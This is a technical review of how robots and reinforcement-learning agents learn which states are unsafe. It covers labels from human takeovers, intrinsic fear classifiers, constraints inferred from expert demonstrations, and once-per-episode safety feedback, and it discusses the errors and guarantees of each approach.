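In more recent work on robot learning, a supervisor usually takes control of the robot instead of approving each action. This gives several possible labels at once, because the robot's last action may have been bad, the person's action may be better, and any actions the person let pass may have been acceptable.

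Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used all of this information in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their method trains a network to give a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the robot action it replaced. Other actions get their values from the steps that follow, so the effect of a takeover spreads to earlier states. Without a reward function, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned within 15 minutes to follow a person or avoid collisions.

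The method assumes that people take over because of a bad action and then do better themselves. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked both assumptions with eight people supervising a simulated robot arm for about 200,000 steps. The researchers used a fully trained policy to estimate how close each state was to success. By that measure, the robot's actions were about as good at the moment of takeover as at other times, but in the steps before it, the robot had stalled or moved further from success.

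The corrections were unreliable too. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant and the task, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

These results come from ordinary manipulation tasks, such as lifting and placing objects, where participants took over when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. Someone guarding against injury might behave differently. But takeovers like these are common in robot training, and reusing them as unsafe-state labels will mark many slow states as dangerous.

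Takeovers are also hard to predict. The study's best model, which used recent progress to predict them, caught 60.6% of takeovers in held-out data, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A Blocker with that precision would raise almost five false alarms for every correct block. The model used only one measure of progress, so a classifier with more inputs might do better.

Rewarding the human's corrections can teach a robot to get stuck. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for steps under human control, so that it explores similar actions. In a standard critic, this bonus would also raise the estimated value of the states just before the takeover, and the robot would learn to seek them out. They prevent this by estimating future value with a second critic trained only on the task reward. When they removed this separation, the robot succeeded less often as the bonus grew.

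The decision to take over also depends on the stakes and the effort involved. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Their model gives the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

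where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The full model averages this over the actions the person might take. If the person's action is better by 1 and taking over costs no effort, the probability is 84%. If c is 2, it drops to 16%, although the robot's behaviour is just as bad. When the controls are awkward, a lack of takeovers is therefore poor evidence of safety.

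The formula uses the expected value of the robot's action because the person must decide whether to intervene before seeing what the robot will do. The person may therefore interrupt a robot that was about to stop by itself, and nobody can check afterwards that the resulting label was a false alarm.

Better records would remove some of this ambiguity. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends storing what triggered each takeover, the action the robot proposed, the action it carried out and the outcome. In its example of a robot washing a cup, an operator might step in to prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the job, but only a takeover to prevent a drop is a safety label.

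### Takeovers that come too late

Even a person who takes over because of danger needs time to react. The robots that Peng and colleagues trained chose a new action every 0.2 seconds. If a supervisor takes one second to respond, the penalty falls on an action five steps after the one that alarmed them, and the earlier action counts as one they allowed. The Atari overseers avoided this by slowing the game, which is impossible with a falling robot.

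One remedy is to label every step in a fixed window before the takeover as unsafe. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that this works poorly when delays vary. In its driving simulations, human supervisors sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would correct itself, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. A 30-step window therefore contained both harmless and harmful actions.

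Zhu and colleagues instead asked supervisors to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had happened or that they could no longer prevent. The method treats this rating as the amount of accumulated error the supervisor tolerated. A stretch of driving that led to a takeover at level 3 must contain more error than one that passed without a takeover at level 3 or below. The method learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons.

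With this method, 34% of runs on a simulated motorway ended early because the car crashed or left the road, compared with 85% for a method that only imitated the supervisors' corrections. A window-based method, which labelled steps as good only if they came more than 30 steps before a takeover, failed in every run. The difference between this method and the window-based one was smaller in the other two settings, with 23.6% of runs ending early against 29.9% at a roundabout, and 39.9% against 43.8% at an intersection.

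The method relied on accurate ratings. When the researchers replaced each supervisor's rating with the delay they had asked the supervisor to aim for, the share of motorway runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. That was still better than the alternatives, but errors in describing the delay removed almost half of the method's advantage.

The researchers isolated the effect of delay by testing a simulated humanoid robot with a programmed supervisor and keeping the amount of data constant. With the imitation method, their measure of early terminations rose from 2.14 with short delays to 4.33 with medium ones and 6.69 with long ones. When the supervisor takes over late, the robot gets examples of how to recover from serious trouble but few of how to avoid it.

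### Differences between operators

Two people watching the same robot may label different moments as unsafe. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually got stuck at a point the researchers had chosen in advance, and participants could intervene once.

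Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users. They responded to obvious signs such as a pause or a nearby wall, while people who knew the robot gave it time to recover on its own. The scenario affected timing more than expertise did. The difference between groups is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because only five participants were experienced and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent.

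It isn't obvious whether novices' or experts' labels are better for safety. A novice's early intervention is a false alarm if the robot would have recovered, but a useful warning if it would not have. Experts raise fewer false alarms but intervene later, when there may be little time left to act. A classifier trained on both groups' labels, with no record of who gave each one, would learn a boundary that neither group uses.

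Operators also differ in how much they intervene. In *I3L* (2026), three people each supervised a robot learning to hang up mugs over three rounds of 25 episodes. The share of time under human control, counted from the start of training, fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The robot probably improved, but part of the fall could come from operators trusting it more. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to become less attentive as a policy gets better, which would lower the takeover rate even if the number of dangerous states stayed the same.

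A single operator can be inconsistent too. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 human demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. The actions for picking up the knot were similar, but actions varied widely in states that required precision. The paper's method uses a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state to keep the robot close to the human example where people act consistently and let it deviate further where they don't.

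The robot reached a 90% success rate at least twice as fast as with HIL-SERL, a leading method for learning from takeovers. The same idea could show where safety labels are unreliable, but it can't detect mistakes that people make consistently. People's actions vary little in such states, so the method keeps the robot close to the mistake.

### Letting the agent ask for help

Several methods reduce the work people must do by having software decide when help is needed. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler that chooses among the learning policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a programmed routine for the task. The scheduler also periodically runs the policy without help for a while to check how well it performs.

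Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL, and the human intervention rate fell from 54.03% to 0.77%. However, the scheduler learns from task reward and a penalty for assistance, so it has no separate signal for danger. People could still take over as a safety override, so someone had to be ready to do so. By the labour formula, rare takeovers also mean that each human safety label takes more labour.

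In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues had the agent request help when it predicted that it had reached a state it could not leave, such as after pushing an object off a table. A person then reset the scene and answered questions about whether earlier states were irreversible. Since every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, the algorithm could find the first one by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining stretch. About 10 answers are enough to label 1,000 states this way. On object manipulation tasks, the agent needed only around 100 interventions in 3 million steps.

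Because this method labels many states from each answer, one wrong answer can mislabel many of them. Suppose an object falls at step 300 of 1,024, and the person mistakenly says that the robot could still recover at step 512. The algorithm labels the first 512 states as reversible, so it misses 213 irreversible states. It then asks only about later states, which are all irreversible, so correct answers to those questions don't reveal the mistake. The method also fails for temporary harms. A robot that bumps into someone and drives away is in an unsafe state only briefly, and the states before and after it may both be safe.

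The algorithm from Bennett and colleagues similarly needs few labels, and its guarantee also requires every one to be correct. It uses a label for an action only when the remaining candidate safety rules disagree about that action. In a simulated test, it needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, though these still add up over a long training run.

A person who gives a wrong answer once in a hundred questions has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions correctly. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise that to about 97% if the mistakes were independent, but they often aren't. An owner who doesn't realise that the cleaning robot can damage an electrical cord will call the action safe all three times.

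## Classifiers trained on past failures and on demonstrations

An agent's own failures can also supply labels, without anyone watching. If a program can recognise a crash after it happens, it can label the moments before the crash as dangerous. A classifier trained on those labels may warn the agent before the next crash.

### Intrinsic fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues wanted to prevent the kind of forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action and trains on a store of past experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, the store contains fewer examples of it, so the network gradually forgets them.

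Intrinsic fear keeps dangerous states in a separate store, where newer experience can't crowd them out. When a catastrophe occurs, the program adds the k states before it to the danger store and the earlier states of the episode to a safe store. The number k is called the fear radius. After every step, a second network, the fear model, trains on a batch drawn half from each store, with label 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Its output F(s) lies between 0 and 1. Training also draws a random batch of past steps from the DQN's own store and, for each one, moves the estimate for the action taken towards

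target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and λ sets the weight of the fear. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero, because training was more stable that way.

The fear model is meant to predict the probability of a catastrophe within k steps, but drawing half of each batch from the danger store inflates its output. Suppose 5% of all stored states are dangerous, and a certain kind of state makes up the same share of each store. Then 5% of visits to that kind of state came shortly before a catastrophe, but the fear model will rate it at about 0.5.

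### Choosing how far back to label

The labels depend heavily on k. For example, a delivery robot might fall down a staircase at step 10. During steps 1 to 4 it waits for a door to open. At steps 5 and 6 it speeds up towards the stairs but could still brake, and from step 7 it is moving too fast to stop.

| k | Steps labelled dangerous | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 and 9 | The robot is already doomed when the warning comes |
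| 5 | 5 to 9 | The warning starts while the robot can still brake |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | Waiting for the door counts as dangerous |

With k = 2, the labels miss steps 5 and 6, the only steps at which a warning would have helped. The DQN can still carry the penalty back to earlier states through its own estimates, but it could do the same with a penalty for the fall itself, so the fear model adds little. With k = 9, the robot learns to treat the door as dangerous. Episodes in which it waits there and then crosses the hall safely will lower the danger score for waiting, so that score partly reflects how badly the robot was driving at the time.

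Lipton and colleagues ran into the first problem on Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model gave a warning only during the last 5 moves, too late to save the pole. In the better runs it often gave scores of 0.1 to 0.5, and they suspect this gradual rise gave the agent more to learn from. They settled on k = 20 for Cart-Pole and k = 5 for their other environments. A fixed k can't suit every failure even within one environment, since a robot may slip on a wet floor with one step's notice but take twenty steps to build up too much speed.

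### What the two theorems guarantee

Subtracting fear from the learning target changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so it could cost reward. The first theorem limits that cost. Let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let π* be the best policy for reward alone, and suppose it spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. If π̃ is the best policy once the fear penalty counts, then

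η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The penalty lowers π*'s score by at most λε. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, it scores at least as high as the penalized π*, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. π̃ therefore earns at most λε less reward per step than π*. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, which the researchers used in one environment, the bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%, because the possible loss then equals the largest possible reward. A large k makes such a high ε more likely by widening the danger zone until the best policy has to pass through it.

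The second theorem deals with an imperfect fear model. It bounds L, the average return the agent loses by training with a learned classifier instead of a perfect one:

L = O( λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γₚ) · (VC + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γₚ)/(1 − γₚ) )

N is the number of labelled examples, VC measures how flexible the classifier is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. γₚ is the discount factor the agent plans with, which may be smaller than the true γ. If γₚ = γ, the second term disappears and the first becomes λ(VC + log(1/δ))/N, so doubling the number of examples halves the bound.

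The O hides a large constant. In the proof, the bound on the classifier's error rate is 3,200 × (VC + log(1/δ))/N. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound falls below 100% only with more than 3.2 million examples. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that errors shrink with more data than as a guide to how much data is enough.

Both theorems concern return, not the number of catastrophes. The first proof implies that π̃ visits the danger zone no more often than π*, since π̃ can't get more reward than π* but must do at least as well after the penalty is subtracted. But if the agent can get more reward by dying, π* may visit the danger zone often, and the theorem doesn't limit how many of those visits end in a catastrophe. The perfect classifier in the second theorem is perfect only at reproducing the k-step labels. If k is too small, the classifier will warn too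 late, and more data won't correct this.

The second theorem also requires training data that match the states the agent will later visit. Each update of the fear model changes the policy, which then reaches different states. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for this mismatch, proportional to λ and to the change in how often the policy visits each state. Collecting more labels from the old policy does not shrink this term. The camera that couldn't see below the workbench is an extreme case, because almost all the early labels came from places the arm later stopped visiting.

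### Results in games

Intrinsic fear succeeded most clearly on Adventure Seeker, a toy problem that Lipton and colleagues designed to expose forgetting. A player on a slope earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A plain DQN quickly learned to stay on the slope, but then switched to always moving uphill. With k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing a plain DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help, which suggests that remembering them was not enough and that the labels on the preceding states mattered.

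Results were less consistent on three Atari games, where a catastrophe meant losing a life. In Asteroids the agent earned more reward and died less often. In Seaquest it earned significantly more reward but died about as often as the plain DQN, and the researchers suggest it may have been trading lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly, which is a gain in learning speed more than in safety. In these games λ was only 0.5, so the reward from taking risks could outweigh the penalty.

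### Danger classifiers in unfamiliar environments

In all of these tests, the agent trained and played in the same environment. In Pong, the Blocker from Saunders and colleagues also worked for agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm, but the screen and the forbidden zone stayed the same.

In experiments with agents trained on a limited number of environments, even agents that performed perfectly in training could fail dangerously in unseen ones. Simple changes, such as adding a blocking classifier and averaging over several networks, significantly reduced catastrophes in a gridworld, but similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a platform game with many different levels. This may be because a dangerous cell in a gridworld looks much the same wherever it appears, while the danger of a jump in a platform game depends on speed, distance and what lies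 beyond the gap. The networks' uncertainty still helped predict catastrophes in CoinRun, so it might be used to call for human help even where the classifier can't identify which action to block.

### Predicting the number of steps to failure

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, replaced the single cut-off at k with a count. After each episode, their method labels every state with the number of steps that remained before an unsafe state. In the staircase example, step 9 gets 1 and step 5 gets 5. If the episode contains no unsafe state, every state gets the maximum value, called the safety horizon. A network learns to predict a probability distribution over these counts, so it can distinguish a state that always leads to failure in five steps from one that sometimes leads to failure in two steps and sometimes doesn't lead to failure at all.

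Mani and colleagues add the predicted distribution to the agent's observations instead of subtracting a penalty, and let the agent learn how to use it. They illustrate the reason with a gridworld island surrounded by water. After a few early drownings, a DQN gave low values to every cell. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start and never reliably reached the goal. When the researchers gave it the true distance to the nearest water, it could tell risky cells from safe ones and learned the task.

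In the main experiments, the agents had to learn these distances themselves. Adding the distances to CPO, a constrained method, cut the number of times a simulated hand dropped a pen during training from 6,667 to 4,797. In a driving task, it raised the success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced the total cost of collisions from 2,715 to 1,997. The gains varied by method. For CRPO, another constrained method, the driving cost fell only from 2,966 to 2,889, well within the variation between the five training runs.

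This approach still depends on correct labels for the unsafe states, which it takes from the cost signal or the end of an episode. The counts can also be wrong. If an episode reaches its time limit one step before a crash, every state in it gets the maximum value. A harmless state gets a low count if the agent made a mistake soon afterwards, because the count depends on what the agent did next. For some of their methods, Mani and colleagues discard data from older policies to keep the counts relevant, but this also discards some of the failures that Lipton and colleagues took care to keep.

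An agent that learns from its own failures has to fail first. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead gave the agent a few examples of dangerous behaviour. A network with an external memory compares the agent's recent camera images with these stored sequences and turns the similarity into a fear signal. In a simulated street scene where death ends the episode without any negative reward, the agent learned to avoid dying. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviour that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders. In this report's terms, the agent had more or fewer false alarms. The method treats every example as dangerous, so the agent would learn to fear a harmless sequence if someone supplied one by mistake.

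### Inferring danger from what experts avoid

Demonstrations by competent people contain few or no failures, but they can still be used to infer which states are unsafe. If an operator known to want the shortest safe route always steers a robot along a 14-cell route when a 10-cell route is available, at least one cell on the shorter route must be unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm divides the space into cells, treats demonstrated routes as safe, and infers other routes that must be unsafe. It then looks for a set of unsafe cells consistent with both the safe and unsafe routes.

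One detour doesn't show which cell on the shorter route is unsafe. A follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), points out that the grid method can guarantee safety only for cells that a demonstration visited. The newer method assumes a general form for the unsafe region, such as a box of unknown size and position, so it can also support conclusions about places that no demonstration visited.

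Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a version called inverse constraint learning that works with neural networks. It needs demonstrations and the reward the expert was pursuing. The algorithm starts with a guess at the constraint and trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under it. It then compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's and looks for the cost function c that best separates them:

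maximise over c: J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

Here J(π, c) is the total cost that c assigns to the learned policy, and J(π_E, c) is the total cost it assigns to the expert. The new c becomes the constraint for the next round. If the policy earned more reward by cutting across a flower bed and the expert never did so, the flower bed gets a high cost, and the next policy has to go around it.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, this yields a policy that earns at least as much as the expert on the demonstrated task and breaks the true constraint hardly more often. The result doesn't require c to be correct everywhere. If two candidate constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations can't show which is right, so Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint the wrong goal for realistic problems. That is reasonable when the robot will repeat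 the same task, but anyone who reuses the learned constraint as an unsafe-state signal for another task relies on it being correct in states the expert never visited.

### Why unvisited states get marked unsafe

A common training technique rewards the learner for varied behaviour, which gives its policy some chance of entering every state it can reach, including many the expert had no reason to visit. Because the algorithm searches for differences between learner and expert, it can improve its objective by penalising all of those states. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do, whether or not it was unsafe.

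Probabilistic methods have a similar weakness. They assume that experts choose randomly among the permitted routes, favoring those that earn more reward. Forbidding an unvisited state removes every route through it, so the demonstrated routes become more probable and the constraint appears to explain them better.

Suppose there are four equally good routes to a printer and the demonstrations use only three. Forbidding the fourth raises the probability of each demonstration from 1/4 to 1/3, so it improves the model's fit however few demonstrations there are. With 20 demonstrations, the missing route is fairly good evidence of a real constraint, because the chance of nobody taking it by luck is only 0.3%. With three demonstrations, that chance is 42%. If people avoid the fourth route because it is dull, and the model doesn't account for dullness, more demonstrations will only make the wrong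 conclusion look more certain.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to distinguish forbidden states from those an expert merely dislikes by using experts with different preferences. In their six-by-six gridworld, one kind of expert liked to walk on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm received 20 unlabelled routes, sorted them into two groups, and looked for tiles that both groups avoided. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither kind of expert had visited. A threshold stops the algorithm from adding tiles that barely improve the fit, but it did not prevent these false alarms.

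The same method would also permanently miss any dangerous tile that an expert had strayed onto even once, because it considers only unvisited tiles as possible constraints. The demonstrations in the experiment contained no such mistakes because the water was impassable.

More varied demonstrations reduce the false alarms. Kim and colleagues combine several tasks that share a constraint, such as serving food and washing up in a kitchen where the robot must not break plates. States that one task leaves unvisited may be routine in another. However, their condition for recovering a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each policy must give up some reward because of the constraint. A six-by-six grid with five actions would need 180 policies.

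### Treating unvisited states as unknown

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, look for policies that must be safe, because they can't identify the unsafe states. They summarise each demonstrated policy by its average features, such as time spent speeding or close to another car. If the costs are weighted sums of these features, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. For example, if one safe driver speeds 8% of the time and tailgates 2%, and another never speeds but tailgates 6%, a policy with 4% of each is halfway between them and must be safe. A policy with 8% speeding and 6% tailgating might also be safe, but the method rules it out because its safety doesn't follow from the demonstrations.

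The guarantee holds even if the drivers' goals are unknown, provided that every demonstration is safe and the features are the right ones. Like the limit in a CMDP, it applies to averages, so it doesn't prevent individual unsafe moments. In a simulated road junction, the method stayed safe throughout but needed around 200 demonstrations to earn high reward. When the program couldn't find a policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there.

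Kim and colleagues object that an agent confined to mixtures of past behaviour can't generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The junction experiment is partial evidence against this, because the method learned only from left and right turns yet produced a policy that drove straight on safely and with good reward. But the straight route shared its features with the turns, and a task with new features would fall outside the safe set.

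Other recent work tries to avoid outright bans. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) keeps the estimated value of actions in undemonstrated states lower, on average, than in demonstrated ones. The agent therefore prefers familiar states but can still learn to return to safety from unfamiliar ones. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot without unsafe examples.

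### Learned constraints include doomed states

Even with ideal demonstrations, the learned unsafe set differs from the set of failure states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable. In its example of a robot that must avoid a tree, the learned set includes both the tree and the area around it where a collision is unavoidable. An expert stays out of both, so the demonstrations contain nothing to distinguish them.

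This is useful for a safety filter, which needs to act before a state is doomed, and it removes the need to choose k. But which states are doomed depends on the vehicle. The car heading for the curb at 80 km/h needed about 31 metres to stop, and one that brakes half as hard needs about 62. If engineers learn the constraint from the first car and install it in the second, it will classify every position between 31 and 62 metres from an obstacle as safe at that speed, even though the second car can no longer stop in time.

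### Three ways to label the same demonstrations

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) compares three ways of producing labels for a safety filter. A control barrier function gives each state a number B that is zero or more inside a safe set. The filter changes the robot's planned action only as much as needed to ensure that B falls more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the robot never leaves the set. Training a neural network to compute B requires examples of safe and unsafe states.

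The first method, iDBF, simulates actions that the expert would be unlikely to choose in each demonstrated state and labels the resulting states unsafe. The second, ROCBF, labels states unsafe if they lie at the edge of the region that the demonstrations cover. The third, Yang and Sibai's own, uses inverse constraint learning. It compares the expert's behaviour with that of a controller that pursues the same goal without regard for safety, and attributes the differences to the expert avoiding danger.

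The researchers plotted the labels for an inverted pendulum and compared them by eye with the true ones. iDBF labelled many states unsafe that lay among the safe ones, because a single unusual action from one demonstrated state often led to a state close to another demonstrated one. ROCBF put most of its unsafe labels around the edge of the demonstrated region but also marked states near the centre, the pendulum's goal, as unsafe. Inverse constraint learning produced the labels closest to the true ones, covering most of the failure states along with states that led to failure.

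The next table shows how filters trained on these labels performed. Each cell gives the collision rate followed by the success rate, and the last column is for a filter trained on correct labels.

| Task | ROCBF | Inverse constraint learning | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passing a round obstacle | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
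| Car with constant speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

On the first task, ROCBF prevented every collision, but the robot reached its goal in fewer than one run in ten because ROCBF had marked some of the states the experts had visited as unsafe. iDBF had collision rates of 2.8% on the pendulum and 65.7% on the quadrotor. The quadrotor was also the hardest case for inverse constraint learning, where some of the collisions came from a shortcut that replaced repeated training of the filter with a coarse search over actions. Without the shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with correct labels.

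The comparison favours inverse constraint learning because the simulated experts followed the method's own baseline controller and departed from it only for safety. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that an expert who departs from that controller for other reasons will cause false alarms. Even in their own test, the method marked the area far from the round obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle.

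The method also needs a threshold for turning the learned cost into a label, and performance was highly sensitive to this threshold. The researchers used values from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the task and suggest choosing the best one on validation data. An engineer needs some independent way to recognise a collision to judge which value is best, so the demonstrations alone aren't enough.

### Learning the numbers in a safety rule

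A classifier's labels can be hard for a person to check. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) learn a readable rule instead. An engineer writes the form of the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and leaves the numbers blank, as in "the robot's position must always stay between a and b".

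The process starts with 10 safe and 10 unsafe runs. An optimiser chooses the rule's numbers to minimise the average of the share of safe runs that the rule rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts. The agent then trains with a cost of 1 whenever it breaks the rule. An expert labels 50 runs of the new policy as safe or unsafe, these join the earlier data, and the cycle repeats until enough of the runs are safe. This took 6 to 17 rounds on average, or roughly 300 to 850 labels, depending on the task.

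In the first task, a robot earned reward for circling as far out as possible between two boundaries. The true limits were −1.20 and 1.00, and the learned ones were −0.93 and 1.064. The learned rule therefore kept the robot out of some permitted space on the left and let it go slightly too far on the right. The strip between 1.00 and 1.064 is small, but the robot is likely to end up there because it earns more reward farther out. At the end of training, the average cost per episode was 8.39, compared with 1.41 for an agent trained with the true rule and 390.3 for one with no rule.

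The second task required learning 16 numbers, the coordinates of eight circular hazards. The learned rule misclassified only 5.3% of runs, but it placed one hazard 0.6 units from its true position. The hazard's radius was 0.4, so the learned circle covered only about a seventh of the real one. An agent using the learned rule had an average cost of 24.3 per episode, compared with 4.9 for an agent that knew the true rule and 48.8 for an unconstrained one. A rule can misclassify few runs and still be badly wrong about one place if few of the labelled runs pass through it.

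These results assume perfect labels, because Yifru and Baheri used the true rule to simulate the expert. A human expert would make mistakes, and these would matter most at the start, when each group has only 10 runs. One wrong label then changes an error rate by about 10 percentage points, so the optimiser may move a boundary to fit it. The next policy trains under that boundary, and the expert sees only the runs that policy produces. If the boundary is too loose, those runs may cross the true limit and give the expert a chance to correct the boundary. If it is too strict, the policy stays inside it, every run is safe, and the process stops with the false alarm still in the rule.

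## One safety label for a whole episode

The simulated expert in Yifru and Baheri's experiments labelled complete runs, and many real labels also cover a whole run. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) point out that judging a self-driving car's whole trip as good or bad is easier than scoring every moment of it. Similarly, a warehouse manager who finds a crushed crate in the morning knows that something went wrong overnight, but not exactly when.

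When a whole episode is labeled unsafe, the learner knows that a violation occurred but not when. A rejected episode of 1,000 steps may contain a single collision, and to avoid another, the agent must work out which steps caused it. This problem is called credit assignment. Yifru and Baheri made it easier by having an engineer write the form of the safety rule in advance. The methods below don't start with such a rule.

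### What episode labels can reveal

Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem multiple-instance learning. The learner receives bags of examples, and a bag counts as positive if at least one example in it is positive. *SafeMIL* (2025), a method for imitating safe behaviour from recorded data, applies this idea with episodes as the bags and their steps as the examples.

*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, by Blum and Kalai, shows that bag labels can be enough for learning to classify individual examples. If the examples in a bag are independent, the problem reduces to learning from individual labels with errors in one direction only. Suppose each step of an episode has a 2% chance of being unsafe, whatever happens at the other steps, and the evaluator rejects any episode with an unsafe step. In 20-step episodes, every unsafe step is in a rejected episode, but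 only 32% of safe steps are, so the learner can tell the two apart with enough episodes. In 100-step episodes, 86% of safe steps are in rejected episodes, so the gap narrows and the learner needs more data.

Each step in a real episode leads to the next, so the steps are not independent. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2012) gives a case in which the labels don't help find the positive examples. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative example, every bag is labeled positive, and the labels don't distinguish the two kinds of example. An untrained robot that hits something in every episode produces this kind of data.

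*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies the range between one label per episode and one per step. It divides each episode into equal segments and gives the agent feedback at the end of each. Using more segments locates the problem more precisely but requires more labels.

### Copying the verdict to every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator looks at a segment, which may be the whole episode, and marks it unsafe if the agent entered an unsafe state at any point. A neural network then estimates p(s, a), the probability that a given state and action are safe.

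Chirra and colleagues tried the natural approach, which is to multiply these probabilities to get the chance that the whole segment is safe, then adjust the network until its predictions match the evaluator's labels. But over a long segment the product approaches zero. Even if every step has a probability of 0.95, the product over 500 steps is less than one in a hundred billion. When they trained this way, the gradients used to update the network either vanished or exploded.

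RLSF instead gives each step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual steps. With unlimited data, the classifier's output would be

p(s, a) = visits in accepted segments / visits in all labelled segments

The method assigns a cost of 1 when this value falls below one half and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 episodes of a delivery robot and rejects 40 because the robot fell down the stairs. The counts below are invented, and the robot visits each state at most once per episode.

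| State | Accepted episodes | Rejected episodes | p | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the charging bay | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| In the corridor beside the stairs | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

The fall gets the right label because it never occurs in an accepted episode. The charging bay also gets the right label, although 40 of its 100 copied labels are wrong. The corridor is wrongly labeled unsafe, since the robot sometimes drives through it safely. If the evaluator had rejected 60 episodes, p for the charging bay would have dropped to 0.40, and the robot would have learned that its starting point was unsafe.

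Copying can therefore cause false alarms but no misses if the evaluator's labels are correct and cover every state. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost is then never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The method also marks states as unsafe when the agent can no longer avoid failure. For example, states in which a robot can no longer avoid falling down the stairs appear only in rejected episodes, even before the robot falls.

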